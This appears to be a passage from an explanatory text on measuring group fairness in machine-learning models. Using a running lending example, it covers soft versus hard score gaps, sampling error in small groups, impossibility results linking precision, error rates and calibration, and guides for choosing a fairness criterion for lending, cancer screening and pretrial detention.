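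Checking ever finer groups is only a partial remedy. Ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 combinations, many of which will contain almost nobody. Even with unlimited data, any imperfect model looks unfair to the group made up of exactly the people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore test only subgroups that a restricted class of rules can describe, and they weight each subgroup's deviation by its share of the population, so a 50-point shortfall for 1 percent of people counts the same as a 1-point shortfall for half the population.

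### What changes with soft scores

Replacing the decision $f(X)$ with the score in the linear-fractional formula gives the statistic for soft scores. The approval rate becomes the group's average score, and the true positive rate becomes the average score among repayers. Buyl and colleagues point out that these averages are exactly the expected rates if the lender decides by lottery, giving an applicant who scores 0.7 a 70 percent chance of approval. They also warn that in practice someone may apply a threshold to the scores instead, and then the averages need not match the actual rates.

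Groups with equal average scores can receive unequal decisions, as in the earlier example of women who all score 0.45. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the direction of the gap also depends on the threshold. In one group, four members score 0.4 and a fifth scores 0.9. In the other, all six members score 0.5. Both averages are 0.5, so the soft gap is zero. At a threshold of 0.5, the model accepts one person in five from the first group and everyone from the second, a gap of 80 percentage points. At 0.6, it accepts one in five from the first group and nobody from the second, a gap of 20 points in the other direction.

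A group's average score equals its acceptance rate averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so the soft gap is the average of the hard gaps, with gaps in opposite directions cancelling. In the example, the 80-point gap applies to a tenth of the range of thresholds (0.4 to 0.5) and the 20-point gap to four tenths (0.5 to 0.9). Each contributes 0.08, with opposite signs, so they cancel. The soft gap can therefore never be larger than the average size of the hard gaps, as Han and colleagues prove, but it can be far smaller. They propose reporting the average size itself, which is 0.16 here. It is zero only if the two groups have the same distribution of scores, and then every threshold gives parity.

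That is a sensible requirement where the threshold moves, as it does for a university whose number of places changes from year to year. A lender with one fixed threshold needs parity only at that threshold, and may find the stricter measure needlessly demanding. For such a lender the soft gap is a poor guide. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proves that the soft and hard gaps can differ by almost 1, the largest amount possible, and that no constant factor converts one into the other. The soft gap can be large even when the hard gap is zero, as happens when both groups are above the threshold but one is far above it. Parity at one threshold also doesn't guarantee parity at another. In an example from *Fairness Metrics* (2020), one set of scores gives demographic parity at a threshold of 0.49 but not at 0.55.

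Developers still use soft statistics because training needs a measure that changes smoothly as the scores change, and a hard decision jumps from 0 to 1. As a compromise, they can pass the scores through a steep S-shaped curve centred on the threshold. A steeper curve brings the result closer to the hard statistic but weakens the training signal for anyone whose score is not near the threshold.

### Sampling error

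Test data are a sample, and two groups that the model treats alike in the long run will rarely have identical statistics in one sample. If the 200 loan applicants are a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 10-point gap in approval rates, by the usual formula, is about −4 to 24 points, so the lender cannot rule out that the true gap is zero. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the interval would be about 6 to 14 points.

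The amount of data available for a test depends on the statistic's denominator, not just on the size of the file. Smith, Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *FAIRMETRICS*, a software package for R, show this with hospital patients who had respiratory failure. They trained a model on 700 patients to predict death within 28 days and tested it on the other 1,076. They computed intervals by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the test set at random many times, with repeats allowed, to see how much the statistic varies. The model flagged 17 percent of women and 8 percent of men, and the interval for this 9-point gap was 5 to 13. Precision was 62 percent for women and 66 percent for men, but the interval for that gap was much wider, from −21 to 13 points, because only flagged patients count towards precision. These data can show that the model flags women more often, but not whether its flags are less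 reliable for women.

Many small groups create a further problem, because chance then makes the model look less fair than it is. Take 100 groups of 50 people, and a model that is right 80 percent of the time in every group. By luck some groups will come out above 80 percent and others below, and the gap between the best and the worst will typically be close to 30 points. Lum and colleagues simulated all the common summary measures and found that every one overstated the true disparity. For the variance across groups they give the exact amount:

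$$\text{expected observed variance} = \text{true variance} + \text{average sampling variance of the groups}$$

In the example the true variance is 0, and the sampling variance is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032. The bias also distorts comparisons between features. A model that is equally good for everyone will seem to discriminate more by language than by age if the data contain 15 age groups and 40 languages of equal size.

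Ordinary bootstrapping makes this worse because the observed rates already vary by chance, and resampling from them adds a second layer of noise. When Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with no disparity, the 95 percent bootstrap intervals for the variance contained the true value in none of 1,000 runs. Subtracting the sampling variance once did not help, but when both layers of noise were subtracted, the intervals contained the true value in 93 to 99.7 percent of runs across four scenarios.

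An income model was then tested on US census data with 5 racial groups and 8 age groups, the smallest of which made up 0.1 percent of the test set. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear disparities in the true positive rate by race and by age. The corrected intervals included zero for both, so the apparent disparities could have been noise, though this does not establish parity.

ABCFair's measure is a maximum over groups, so it has the same upward bias. This bias adds to the gap between intersectional and parallel groups that already follows from the weighted-average argument. The large size of the census datasets, at least 620,000 records each, limits the bias, but it could be substantial in the smallest dataset, which covers 856 students.

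### When a gap justifies action

One response is to count only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* calls this the significant excess, defined as the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval. For the 200 loan applicants, the interval includes zero, so the significant excess is zero. For 2,000 applicants with the same rates, it is about 6 points. The measure avoids false alarms about tiny groups, but it gives a real and serious disparity a score of zero until the system has processed enough members of the group for the interval to exclude zero.

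Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, try not to treat a lack of evidence as parity. They combine the size of the gap, the probability that the true gap exceeds a level that matters, the width of the confidence interval and the number of relevant cases in the smaller group. How much evidence they require depends on the setting, including the downsides of acting and the harm of waiting. The result is one of four recommendations: mitigate, collect more data, monitor, or do nothing.

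In Fan and Wang's simulations, a rule that looked only at the size of the gap raised a false alarm in 37.4 percent of cases where no action was needed and missed 16 percent of real biases. The combined rule cut these figures to 3.7 and 4.8 percent. The average loss from its decisions fell by only 19 percent, presumably because monitoring and collecting data add losses of their own. Fan and Wang also applied both rules to 38 audits of standard benchmark data. The recommendation was mitigation in 32 audits under the simple rule and in 8 under the combined rule. In the other 24, it changed to "collect more data" in 20 and "monitor" in 4. No one knows which of the 38 gaps were real, so the audits can't show whether the combined rule gives better advice.

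The rule worked poorly when real bias was rare. The version that Fan and Wang had calibrated then had a loss 54.5 percent higher than that of the best possible rule, because it delayed a decision while evidence accumulated slowly. For rare but serious harms, they suggest pooling data from elsewhere, deliberately sampling the affected group, or acting as a precaution.

### Comparing a spread with the right amount of noise

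A test can also go wrong by comparing a gap with the wrong kind of noise. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) report making this mistake in an earlier draft. Their benchmark has language models make hiring, lending and medical triage decisions about invented people. Each profile appears in six versions that differ only in the name, which suggests a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The model scores each version, and the spread is the highest score minus the lowest.

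Language models often give different answers to the same question, so some spread is noise. To measure the noise, the team submitted identical profiles twice and took the difference between the two scores. The average spread across six names was about 2.4 times that difference, which the team read as substantial disparity. But the gap between the highest and lowest of six random numbers is larger, on average, than the gap between two. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the expected gap is 1.13σ for two draws, 1.69σ for three and 2.53σ for six. With no disparity, a six-group spread would therefore average about 2.25 times a two-run difference, and a three-group spread 1.5 times. The observed ratio of 2.4 is only 1.07 times the 2.25 expected from noise alone.

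Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If a model outputs yes at random 10 percent of the time, two runs give different answers with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 percent. Six runs do not all give the same answer with probability 1 − 0.1⁶ − 0.9⁶ = 47 percent, which is 2.6 times as often.

The remedy is to compare the spread across six groups with the spread across six noisy runs. Morla and colleagues estimate the noise spread from repeated runs. They mention a shortcut, dividing the difference between two runs by the inflation factor, but their formula requires multiplying by it. They also shuffle the names at random within each profile and check whether the real arrangement stands out from the shuffled ones. Here they compare the average score of each name group, because shuffling a profile's six scores cannot change the highest or lowest.

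The two corrected tests disagreed when applied to 7,909 decisions by four models. In two combinations of model, task and prompt, the spread exceeded the noise, but no name group scored consistently higher or lower. In four hiring combinations, the spread was within the noise, but the shuffling test showed a consistent difference between names. The difference was small (0.16 to 0.31 standard deviations of the run-to-run noise), and names suggesting white men received the lowest scores in all four.

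## Which criteria can hold at the same time

The lending model satisfies equalized odds but not predictive parity, since its precision is 80 percent in group A and 64 percent in group B. Because the two groups repay at different rates, the lender can close this gap while keeping the error rates equal only if it approves no defaulters.

### Precision and error rates

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an identity that links a group's false positive rate (FPR) to its base rate $p$, its precision (PPV, for positive predictive value) and its true positive rate (TPR). Approved repayers make up a share $p \times \text{TPR}$ of the group, and approved defaulters a share $(1-p) \times \text{FPR}$. By the definition of precision, there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ approved defaulters for every approved repayer. Therefore

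$$(1-p)\,\text{FPR} = \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\; p\,\text{TPR},$$

and dividing by $1-p$ gives

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot \text{TPR}.$$

The first factor is the odds of repayment, which are 60 to 40 (1.5) in group A and 40 to 60 (0.67) in group B. If the groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, the other two factors are equal, so group A's false positive rate must be 2.25 times group B's.

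Suppose the lender raises group B's precision to 80 percent and still approves 32 of the group's 40 repayers. It must then cut the number of approved defaulters from 18 to 8, so that repayers make up 32 of 40 approvals. Group B's false positive rate drops to 8/60, or 13 percent, while group A's stays at 30 percent. Keeping group B's rate at 30 percent would mean approving 18 defaulters, and a precision of 80 percent would then require 72 approved repayers, but group B has only 40.

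Chouldechova used the identity to explain why COMPAS had such unequal error rates for Black and white defendants.

An imperfect model can satisfy all three criteria even when base rates differ. If it never approves a defaulter, its precision is 100 percent and its false positive rate is zero in both groups. A lender that approved half of each group's repayers and no defaulters would therefore satisfy all three, despite missing many good customers. Few lenders can predict well enough to avoid even this one type of error.

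### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result for scores, with no threshold involved. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, the share who repay at each score equals that score.
- Balance for the positive class: repayers have the same average score in both groups.
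- Balance for the negative class: defaulters have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three criteria only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly, giving 1 to everyone who repays and 0 to everyone who defaults.

The proof is short. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to its number of repayers, so the group's average score equals its base rate $p$. Let $y$ be the average score of repayers and $x$ the average score of defaulters. Then $p\,y + (1-p)\,x = p$, which rearranges to

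$$x = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y).$$

The balance conditions require both groups to have the same $x$ and the same $y$. If the groups have different odds of repayment, this is possible only if $y = 1$ and $x = 0$, which is perfect prediction.

In the lending example, the calibrated scores were 0.80 and 0.30 in group A, and 0.64 and 0.16 in group B. Repayers average 0.70 in group A and 0.54 in group B, and defaulters average 0.45 and 0.30, so both balance conditions fail. Yet the decisions based on these scores satisfy equalized odds. A lender can therefore have calibrated scores and equal error rates at one threshold, although people often summarise the theorem as ruling this out. By Chouldechova's identity, precision must still differ between the groups.

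The two results also have different exceptions. The lender that approves half of each group's repayers and no defaulters is an exception to Chouldechova's result but not to Kleinberg's, because precision concerns only approved applicants, whereas calibration covers everyone. Of the people this lender rejects, 43 percent in group A and 25 percent in group B would have repaid. If rejected applicants are scored at those rates and approved applicants score 1, the scores are calibrated, but repayers average 0.71 in group A and 0.63 in group B.

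Equal base rates don't guarantee a useful score either. Giving everyone the base rate as their score meets all three conditions, but it doesn't help the lender distinguish between individuals. Kleinberg and colleagues show that whether a more informative score can also meet them depends on the data. Their theorem applies however the scores are produced, so a human official who estimates risk faces the same conflict.

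### From families to single criteria

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that any two of the three families conflict when base rates differ. A score that satisfies both independence and separation carries no information about the outcome. Only a score that predicts the outcome perfectly satisfies both separation and sufficiency. No score satisfies both independence and sufficiency, because together they would make the base rates equal. Independence requires the two groups to have the same distribution of scores, and sufficiency requires a given score to mean the same chance of repayment in each group.

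A single criterion is less demanding than a whole family. Makhlouf and colleagues point out that predictive parity, unlike full sufficiency, can hold together with demographic parity. Suppose the lender approves 40 people in each group, of whom 32 repay. Approval rates are 40 percent and precision is 80 percent in both groups, but the lender approves 53 percent of the repayers in group A and 80 percent of those in group B. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) shows that, in general, when both criteria hold, the ratio of the true positive rates must be the inverse of the ratio of the base rates. With base rates of 60 and 6 percent, the lender could approve at most a tenth of group A's repayers.

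Defrance and De Bie worked out which combinations of seven criteria are possible: demographic parity, equal opportunity, false positive parity, predictive parity, false omission parity, accuracy parity and treatment equality. They call a combination possible if it can hold over a range of unequal base rates and if every cell of both groups' confusion matrices is free to vary over some range. Demographic parity, predictive parity and false omission parity together fail the first test because they can all hold only if the base rates are equal. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive parity together fail the second because, with unequal base rates, they can all hold only if the lender approves nobody who would repay.

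All 21 pairs of criteria can hold at the same time, but only 5 of the 35 triples can, and no set of four can. There are twelve maximal sets, meaning possible sets to which no other criterion can be added. These are the five triples and the seven pairs that are not part of any possible triple, such as demographic parity with predictive parity.

| Possible triple | Condition when base rates differ |
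|---|---|
| Equal opportunity, predictive parity, treatment equality | Any two imply the third |
| False positive parity, false omission parity, treatment equality | Any two imply the third |
| Equal opportunity, false positive parity, accuracy parity | The model recognises repayers and defaulters equally well |
| Predictive parity, false omission parity, accuracy parity | Approvals and rejections are right equally often |
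| Demographic parity, equal opportunity, false positive parity | The model approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate |

The lender's attempt to equalise precision happens to satisfy the first triple. The lender approves 48 repayers and 12 defaulters in group A and rejects 12 repayers. In group B the figures are 32, 8 and 8, each two-thirds of group A's. Equal opportunity requires the ratio of rejected to approved repayers to be the same in both groups, and predictive parity requires the same of the ratio of approved defaulters to approved repayers. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives the ratio of rejected repayers to approved defaulters, so that ratio is also the same in both groups, as treatment equality requires. The second triple is the same result with the positive and negative classes swapped.

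Defrance and De Bie established the fourth triple numerically, but it can be explained with weighted averages. If approvals and rejections are each right 80 percent of the time, accuracy is 80 percent whatever share of a group the lender approves. If approvals were right more often than rejections, the group with the higher approval rate would have higher accuracy.

Four criteria are too many because the lender can vary only four numbers. It cannot change how many people in a group would repay, so it can choose only how many repayers and how many defaulters to approve in each of the two groups. Each criterion imposes one equation on these numbers, so four independent criteria leave no freedom. Kim, Chen and Talwalkar (2020), in *FACT*, use this structure before any model is trained. They write each criterion as an equation in the cells of the groups' confusion matrices, then search for cell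 values that combine high accuracy with small violations. A developer can see from the result how much accuracy a model would lose under a set of criteria, even in the best case. Whether a model can reach those values using the applicants' features is a separate question, as it is for the twelve maximal sets.

### Demographic parity with equalized odds

The last triple in the table passes both tests but is useless in practice. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, show why. A group's approval rate is $p\,\text{TPR} + (1-p)\,\text{FPR}$. Under equalized odds, both groups have the same TPR and FPR, so subtracting one approval rate from the other gives

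$$\text{gap in approval rates} = (p_A - p_B)(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}).$$

For the lending model this is 0.20 × 0.50, or 10 points, which matches the actual gap. With unequal base rates, the gap is zero only if TPR equals FPR. The lender would then be as likely to approve a defaulter as a repayer, just as if it chose applicants at random.

Bargh and colleagues illustrate the choice with a bank that preselects mortgage applicants. One-third of experienced workers and one-tenth of young workers repay on time. In both groups, the first model selects 70 percent of the people who will repay and 30 percent of those who won't, so it selects 43 percent of experienced workers and 34 percent of young workers overall. If the bank instead selects 30 percent of each group, still including 70 percent of those who will repay, its false positive rates become 10 percent for experienced workers and 26 percent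 for young workers. An auditor who looks only at selection rates would object to the first model but not the second.

Matsui Smola and Smola extend the result to approximate equality:

$$|\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}| \le \frac{\text{gap in approval rates} + \text{larger gap in error rates}}{\text{gap in base rates}}$$

The left side measures how well the model separates repayers from defaulters in either group, and "the larger gap in error rates" means the gap in TPR or FPR, whichever is larger. The lending model meets the bound exactly, since 0.50 = (0.10 + 0)/0.20. At that level of predictive power, the two gaps on the right must add up to at least 10 points, but the lender can choose how to split the total between them.

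| Approved in group B | TPR in B (A: 80%) | FPR in B (A: 30%) | Gap in approval rates | Larger gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 repayers, 18 defaulters | 80% | 30% | 10 points | 0 points |
| 34 repayers, 21 defaulters | 85% | 35% | 5 points | 5 points |
| 36 repayers, 24 defaulters | 90% | 40% | 0 points | 10 points |

For a model on the bound, narrowing one gap widens the other by the same amount, but most models are not on the bound. When Matsui Smola and Smola tested three methods for removing group information from a model's inputs on three standard datasets, most of the results were far from the bound, meaning that the models had larger gaps than their predictive power required.

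### What incompatibility leaves open

When base rates differ, the impossibility results rule out exact equality on certain sets of statistics, but they do not imply that improving one criterion always worsens another. Suppose the lender's first model performed badly on group B, approving 24 of the group's 40 repayers and 24 of its 60 defaulters, and better data on the group then led to the model used so far.

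| | Group A | Group B, first model | Group B, better data |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Precision | 80% | 50% | 64% |

The gaps in the two error rates fall from 20 and 10 points to 0, and the gap in precision falls from 30 points to 16. The remaining 16 points cannot be removed while the error rates stay equal.

A lender may also accept near-equality. If it tolerates gaps of up to 5 points in the true and false positive rates and leaves group A's decisions alone, it maximizes group B's precision by approving 34 repayers and 15 defaulters. That precision is 69 percent, still 11 points below group A's. With better predictions, the lender can keep all three gaps within 5 points. Approving 45 repayers and 6 defaulters in group A, and 32 repayers and 6 defaulters in group B, gives true positive rates of 75 and 80 percent,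 false positive rates of 15 and 10 percent, and precision of 88 and 84 percent.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove an approximate version of their theorem. If a score meets the three conditions to within a small relative error, then either the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. These limits loosen quickly as the error grows. For an error of 1 percent, either the base rates differ by no more than about 11 percentage points or repayers' average score is at least 0.89. For an error of 5 percent, the figures are 32 points and 0.68, limits that many ordinary scores could meet.

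Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, examine this territory in more detail. They begin with false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy. For exact equality on all three with unequal base rates, a model's false positive and false negative rates must be the same, which is a line in the square of all possible pairs of error rates. A tolerance of $\gamma$ widens the line into a band. If the base rates differ by $d$ and $\gamma$ is at most $d/2$, the band covers this share of the square:

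$$\frac{4\gamma}{d} - \frac{4\gamma^2}{d^2}$$

When base rates differ by 20 points, as in the lending example, the share is 19 percent for a tolerance of 1 point and 75 percent for a tolerance of 5 points. These percentages somewhat overstate a lender's options, because the square includes models that do worse than chance.

They found no such formula when they replaced accuracy with precision, so they turned to real data: exam results, loans, diabetes risk, student performance and US census records. A solver searched each dataset for a list of people that kept the gaps in false positive rate, false negative rate and precision within a small margin. It found a suitable list of some length for 29 of 32 combinations of prediction task and sensitive feature. It found none for a German-language exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27 percent for rural students and 9 percent for urban students.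 For diabetes risk, where the base rates were 90 percent for women and 45 percent for men, it found only lists covering 5 to 10 percent of people.

These results are weaker evidence than the count of 29 suggests. The solver chose the lists using everyone's actual outcome, which a real model has to predict. Bell and colleagues therefore leave open how to find a suitable model. Short lists also make a fixed margin easy to meet. If a list covers 5 percent of people and 30 percent of its entries are wrong, false positives make up only 1.5 percent of everyone. False positive rates of 1 and 3 percent would pass a 5-point limit, even though the second is three times the first.

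The conflict also depends on base rates staying fixed. They are fixed in a given dataset, but people may change their behaviour in response to a model. For instance, a fairer chance of a loan may give them more reason to build a good credit record. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) therefore treats base rates as partly a result of the decision rule, whereas the earlier theorems take them as given.

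## Choosing a statistic for a task

When base rates differ, a lender cannot in practice equalise approval rates, error rates and precision all at once, so someone has to decide which of them to equalise. ABCFair leaves that decision to the practitioner. The case for this freedom rests on four premises:

1. No one statistic suits every task.
2. The task shows which benefit or harm the groups should share equally.
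3. Someone can read this off the circumstances and has the standing to do so.
4. A statistic computed from the model's output can express it.

Critics who think error rates are misleading and researchers who define fairness in terms of causes reject the last premise. Someone who accepts it can still doubt the other three.

The best-supported premise is that no one statistic suits every task. Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*, give the example of breast cancer, 99 percent of which occurs in women. If a screening programme recalled 10 percent of women for more tests, demographic parity would require it to recall 10 percent of men, nearly all of them healthy. Equal opportunity avoids this because it compares only people who have cancer. But equal opportunity works badly for a hiring model if the recorded outcome is whether a past manager hired the person.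 Anyone the manager turned away out of prejudice then counts as unqualified, so the criterion doesn't protect them.

Makhlouf and colleagues add that whether a task has facts to check predictions against can depend on how the developer defines the outcome. A college has such facts if it records who later graduated with high grades, but it has only its own past judgements if it records whom it admitted.

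It does not follow that each task has one right statistic. A task might have several defensible ones, or none.

### The questions that selection guides ask

Several teams have published guides for choosing a statistic based on the circumstances of a task. In *Aequitas*, Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) describe trying out their toolkit for auditing models with data scientists and policymakers. Both groups found it hard to navigate so many metrics and had no guidance on which ones mattered for their problem. The team then worked with policymakers on a "fairness tree", a flow chart that leads to a statistic. Others have since drawn similar trees, including one in the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022).

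The central question in the Aequitas tree is whether the decision helps or hurts the person. A fine hurts, so the concern is fining someone who did nothing wrong, which points to false positive parity or predictive parity. Housing assistance helps, and giving it to someone who doesn't need it does that person no harm, so the concern is missing someone in need, which points to equal opportunity or false omission parity.

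Ruf and Detyniecki, who work for the insurer AXA, offer a longer decision tree called the Fairness Compass. Its main questions are these:

- Does the organisation have a policy of favouring a disadvantaged group? If so, the choice is between equal rates and equal numbers. With ten women and two men applying for a job, an employer could interview five women and one man, or two of each.
- Should the criterion accept the difference in base rates? If not, the Compass leads to demographic parity or its conditional version.
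- Do reliable outcomes exist? A biopsy settles whether a tumour is malignant, but a new crime may never come to light. Without reliable outcomes, Ruf and Detyniecki again recommend demographic parity or its conditional version.
- Does precision or recall matter more for fairness? (Recall is another name for the true positive rate.) They suggest precision where a positive prediction brings punishment, and recall where it brings help.
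- Which kind of error is worse? For a user who has chosen recall, the answer leads to equal opportunity, false positive parity or equalized odds.

The last two questions allow inconsistent answers. Recall concerns only people with a positive outcome, but a user who answers "recall" and then "false positives" arrives at false positive parity, which concerns only people with a negative outcome.

Makhlouf and colleagues list 13 considerations, several of which the other guides leave out. One is whether the decision threshold will change. If it will, they recommend criteria for scores, such as calibration. Another is masking, where a prejudiced decision maker arranges the numbers to pass a test. They advise against all group statistics in that case. Their diagram also shows criteria to avoid, such as equal opportunity when false positives are the main concern, since equal opportunity does not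 measure them.

Some of these questions are factual, such as whether the lender has repayment records, but others, such as the one about base rates, are not. Ruf and Detyniecki describe two opposing views of base rates. In the first, a difference between groups in the data reflects a real difference, which a model may use. In the second, the groups are equal, and any difference in the data comes from flawed data or past injustice. A college with unequal exam results across ethnic groups could take either view, so the user of the Compass has to choose between them.

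### Lending, cancer screening and pretrial detention

The table shows where the guides lead for three tasks, with the answers that produce each result.

| Task | Answers | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | The bank wants to raise a disadvantaged group's access to credit | Demographic parity |
| Lending | The bank trusts its records, and refusing creditworthy people is the worse error | Equal opportunity |
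| Lending | The bank trusts its records, and unaffordable loans are the worse error | False positive parity |
| Lending | The bank knows outcomes only for people it approved | Predictive parity |
| Cancer screening | Tests establish who has cancer, and missing a cancer is the worse error | Equal opportunity |
| Pretrial detention | The court trusts arrest records and puts precision first | Predictive parity |
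| Pretrial detention | The court trusts arrest records and thinks first of people who would not reoffend | False positive parity |
| Pretrial detention | The court does not trust arrest records | Demographic parity |

Lending produces four different criteria. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (Buijsman, 2023) applies the Compass twice to the same bank. If the bank wants to improve an underprivileged group's access to credit, the Compass leads to demographic parity. Buijsman finds this intention sensible but cites Liu and colleagues (2018), who showed that demographic parity can leave such a group worse off by giving it more loans that it cannot repay. If the bank has no such policy, trusts its repayment data and worries most about false positives, the Compass leads to false positive parity.

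The lending example suggests that false positive parity gives only partial protection, although Buijsman regards it as the measure that prevents the harm. The lender's model has equal false positive rates, but 18 of its 50 borrowers in group B default (36 percent), compared with 12 of 60 in group A (20 percent). To match group A's approval rate, the lender would have to approve 10 more people in group B, of whom 4 would repay and 6 would default, bringing the defaults to 24 of 60. False positive parity therefore leads to fewer defaults than demographic parity, but removing the remaining difference in default rates between the groups would require predictive parity.

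Ruf and Detyniecki suggest focusing on recall for loans, so that creditworthy applicants in every group have the same chance of approval. Makhlouf and colleagues agree in one part of their survey, but note that a bank would care more about precision, because the interest on a repaid loan is small compared with the loss on a default. In another part, they recommend predictive parity (equal precision) for lending, because a bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. This explains why a bank cannot directly measure equal opportunity (equal recall), but it is no reason to think that fairness requires equal precision.

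All four criteria come from reasonable answers about one task, yet the lender's model passes two of them and fails the other two.

Cancer screening is a much easier case. A flag leads to help, differences in base rates are real, and a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary test, so all three guides lead to equal opportunity. But laboratories examine tissue only from people whom a doctor has sent for a biopsy, so a missed cancer enters the data late or not at all. The choice also depends on what happens after a flag. *Fairness vs Performance* gives the example of a treatment with severe side effects that benefits patients who have the disease and harms those who don't. If a positive prediction led straight to such a treatment, false positives would matter too, and equalized odds would be the better choice.

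For pretrial detention, the guides mostly reproduce the COMPAS dispute. Because detention is a burden, Saleiro and colleagues would have the court look at the share of detentions that are mistaken (Northpointe's standard), the false positive rate (ProPublica's), or both. The Compass favours precision for punitive decisions only if the outcomes are reliable, and Ruf and Detyniecki use reoffending as their example of an outcome that may not be. A court that shares this doubt ends up with demographic parity, which neither side in the dispute defended.

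Ruf and Detyniecki accept that other considerations could lead to a different result for the same case, and they value the Compass partly as a way to document the reasons for a choice. Makhlouf and colleagues warn against reading their diagram "very categorically" and note that the question about precision and recall is often hard to answer. So the task narrows the choice, sometimes to one criterion, but in lending and detention people have to decide what they value before they can use the task to choose a statistic.

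### A guide applied to a real programme

Clear answers to the tree's questions can still lead to an unhelpful statistic. Saleiro and colleagues used their tree in a project with a large US city, which wanted to offer preventive support to the 150 people most likely to return to the criminal justice system within six months. The model selected from about 400,000 people, and 73 percent of its selections were correct, compared with 4.4 percent for a random list. Because the support would help people, the team looked at false negatives. With only 150 places, they considered the false negative rate inappropriate and chose parity in the false omission rate instead. The false omission rate was 5.6 percent for African Americans and 3.5 percent for white people, a disparity of 1.6 to 1.

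At this scale, however, the false omission rate hardly depends on the model. If 4.4 percent of 400,000 people will return, a list of 150 reaches about 110 of those 17,600 people. Of everyone left off the list, 4.37 percent will return, compared with 4.40 percent of the whole population. Each group's false omission rate is therefore almost the same as its base rate. The audit figures imply that the data included about 90,000 African Americans. Even if all 150 places had gone to African Americans who would otherwise return, their false omission rate would have fallen by less than 0.2 points, compared with a gap of 2.1 points.

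The model selected 0.055 percent of African Americans and 0.028 percent of white people. If the selections were equally accurate for both groups, dividing these shares by the base rates implies that African Americans who would return were about 1.2 times as likely to be offered support as white people who would return. By the standard of equal opportunity, the model therefore slightly favoured the group that the audit described as disadvantaged.

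It is also not always clear whether a decision helps or hurts the person it affects. The same team audited a system that flags police officers at risk of misconduct for training, counselling or other programmes. They checked both false discoveries and false omissions, presumably because an officer might experience a flag as support or as a mark against them.

### What each criterion assumes about benefits and claims

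The guides disagree partly because each criterion contains moral assumptions that its formula does not show. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, offer a way to make them explicit. In their framework, anyone who defines group fairness makes four choices:

- how much a decision benefits or harms the person (the utility);
- which groups to compare;
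- which people have an equal claim to the benefit (the "claim differentiator");
- what counts as a just distribution (the "pattern of justice").

In the simplest version, a person's utility depends only on the decision $f$ and the outcome $Y$:

$$U = f\,[w_{11}Y + w_{10}(1-Y)] + (1-f)\,[w_{01}Y + w_{00}(1-Y)]$$

Each of the four weights is the value of one combination of decision and outcome. In lending, $w_{11}$ is the value to the applicant of a loan that they repay, and $w_{10}$ is the value of a loan on which they default. The other two weights cover rejected applicants. A parity criterion then requires people with an equal claim to have the same average utility in each group. *Fairness vs Performance*, which builds on this framework, shows how familiar criteria result from particular choices of utility and claim.

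| Criterion | What counts as the benefit | Who has an equal claim to it |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Approval | Everyone |
| Equal opportunity | Approval | People who would repay |
| False positive parity | Approval | People who would default |
| Predictive parity | Being someone who repays | People whom the lender approved |

People who would repay plausibly have an equal claim to a loan. Predictive parity's assumption that approval creates an equal claim is harder to defend, because approval is the decision whose fairness is in question. The first three criteria also treat approval as equally good for everyone who gets it, whether or not they can repay.

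Changing that last assumption changes the result. Suppose a repaid loan is worth 1 to the borrower, a default is worth −1, and a rejection is worth 0. Group A has 48 repaid loans and 12 defaults among 100 applicants, an average utility of 0.36. Group B has 32 repaid loans and 18 defaults among 100 applicants, an average of 0.14. The model is unfair to group B if everyone has an equal claim, but fair if only people with the same outcome have equal claims, because in both groups applicants who would repay average 0.8 and those who would default average −0.3.

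The same weights help explain how demographic parity can harm the group it is meant to help. Approving 4 more repayers and 6 more defaulters in group B closes the gap in approval rates, but it lowers the group's average utility from 0.14 to 0.12. If a default harmed the borrower only half as much as a repaid loan helped, the average would rise from 0.23 to 0.24. The extra approvals help group B only if a default harms a borrower less than two-thirds as much as a repaid loan helps. A lender cannot tell from the confusion matrix whether this is true.

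Utilities like these fit the linear-fractional form if claims depend on a person's features, outcome or decision. With the weights 1, −1, 0 and 0 and an equal claim for everyone, the functions are $\alpha_0 = 0$, $\beta_0 = 2Y - 1$, $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\beta_1 = 0$. ABCFair's definition of fairness can therefore accommodate different views about benefits and claims, but it always requires equality as the pattern of justice.

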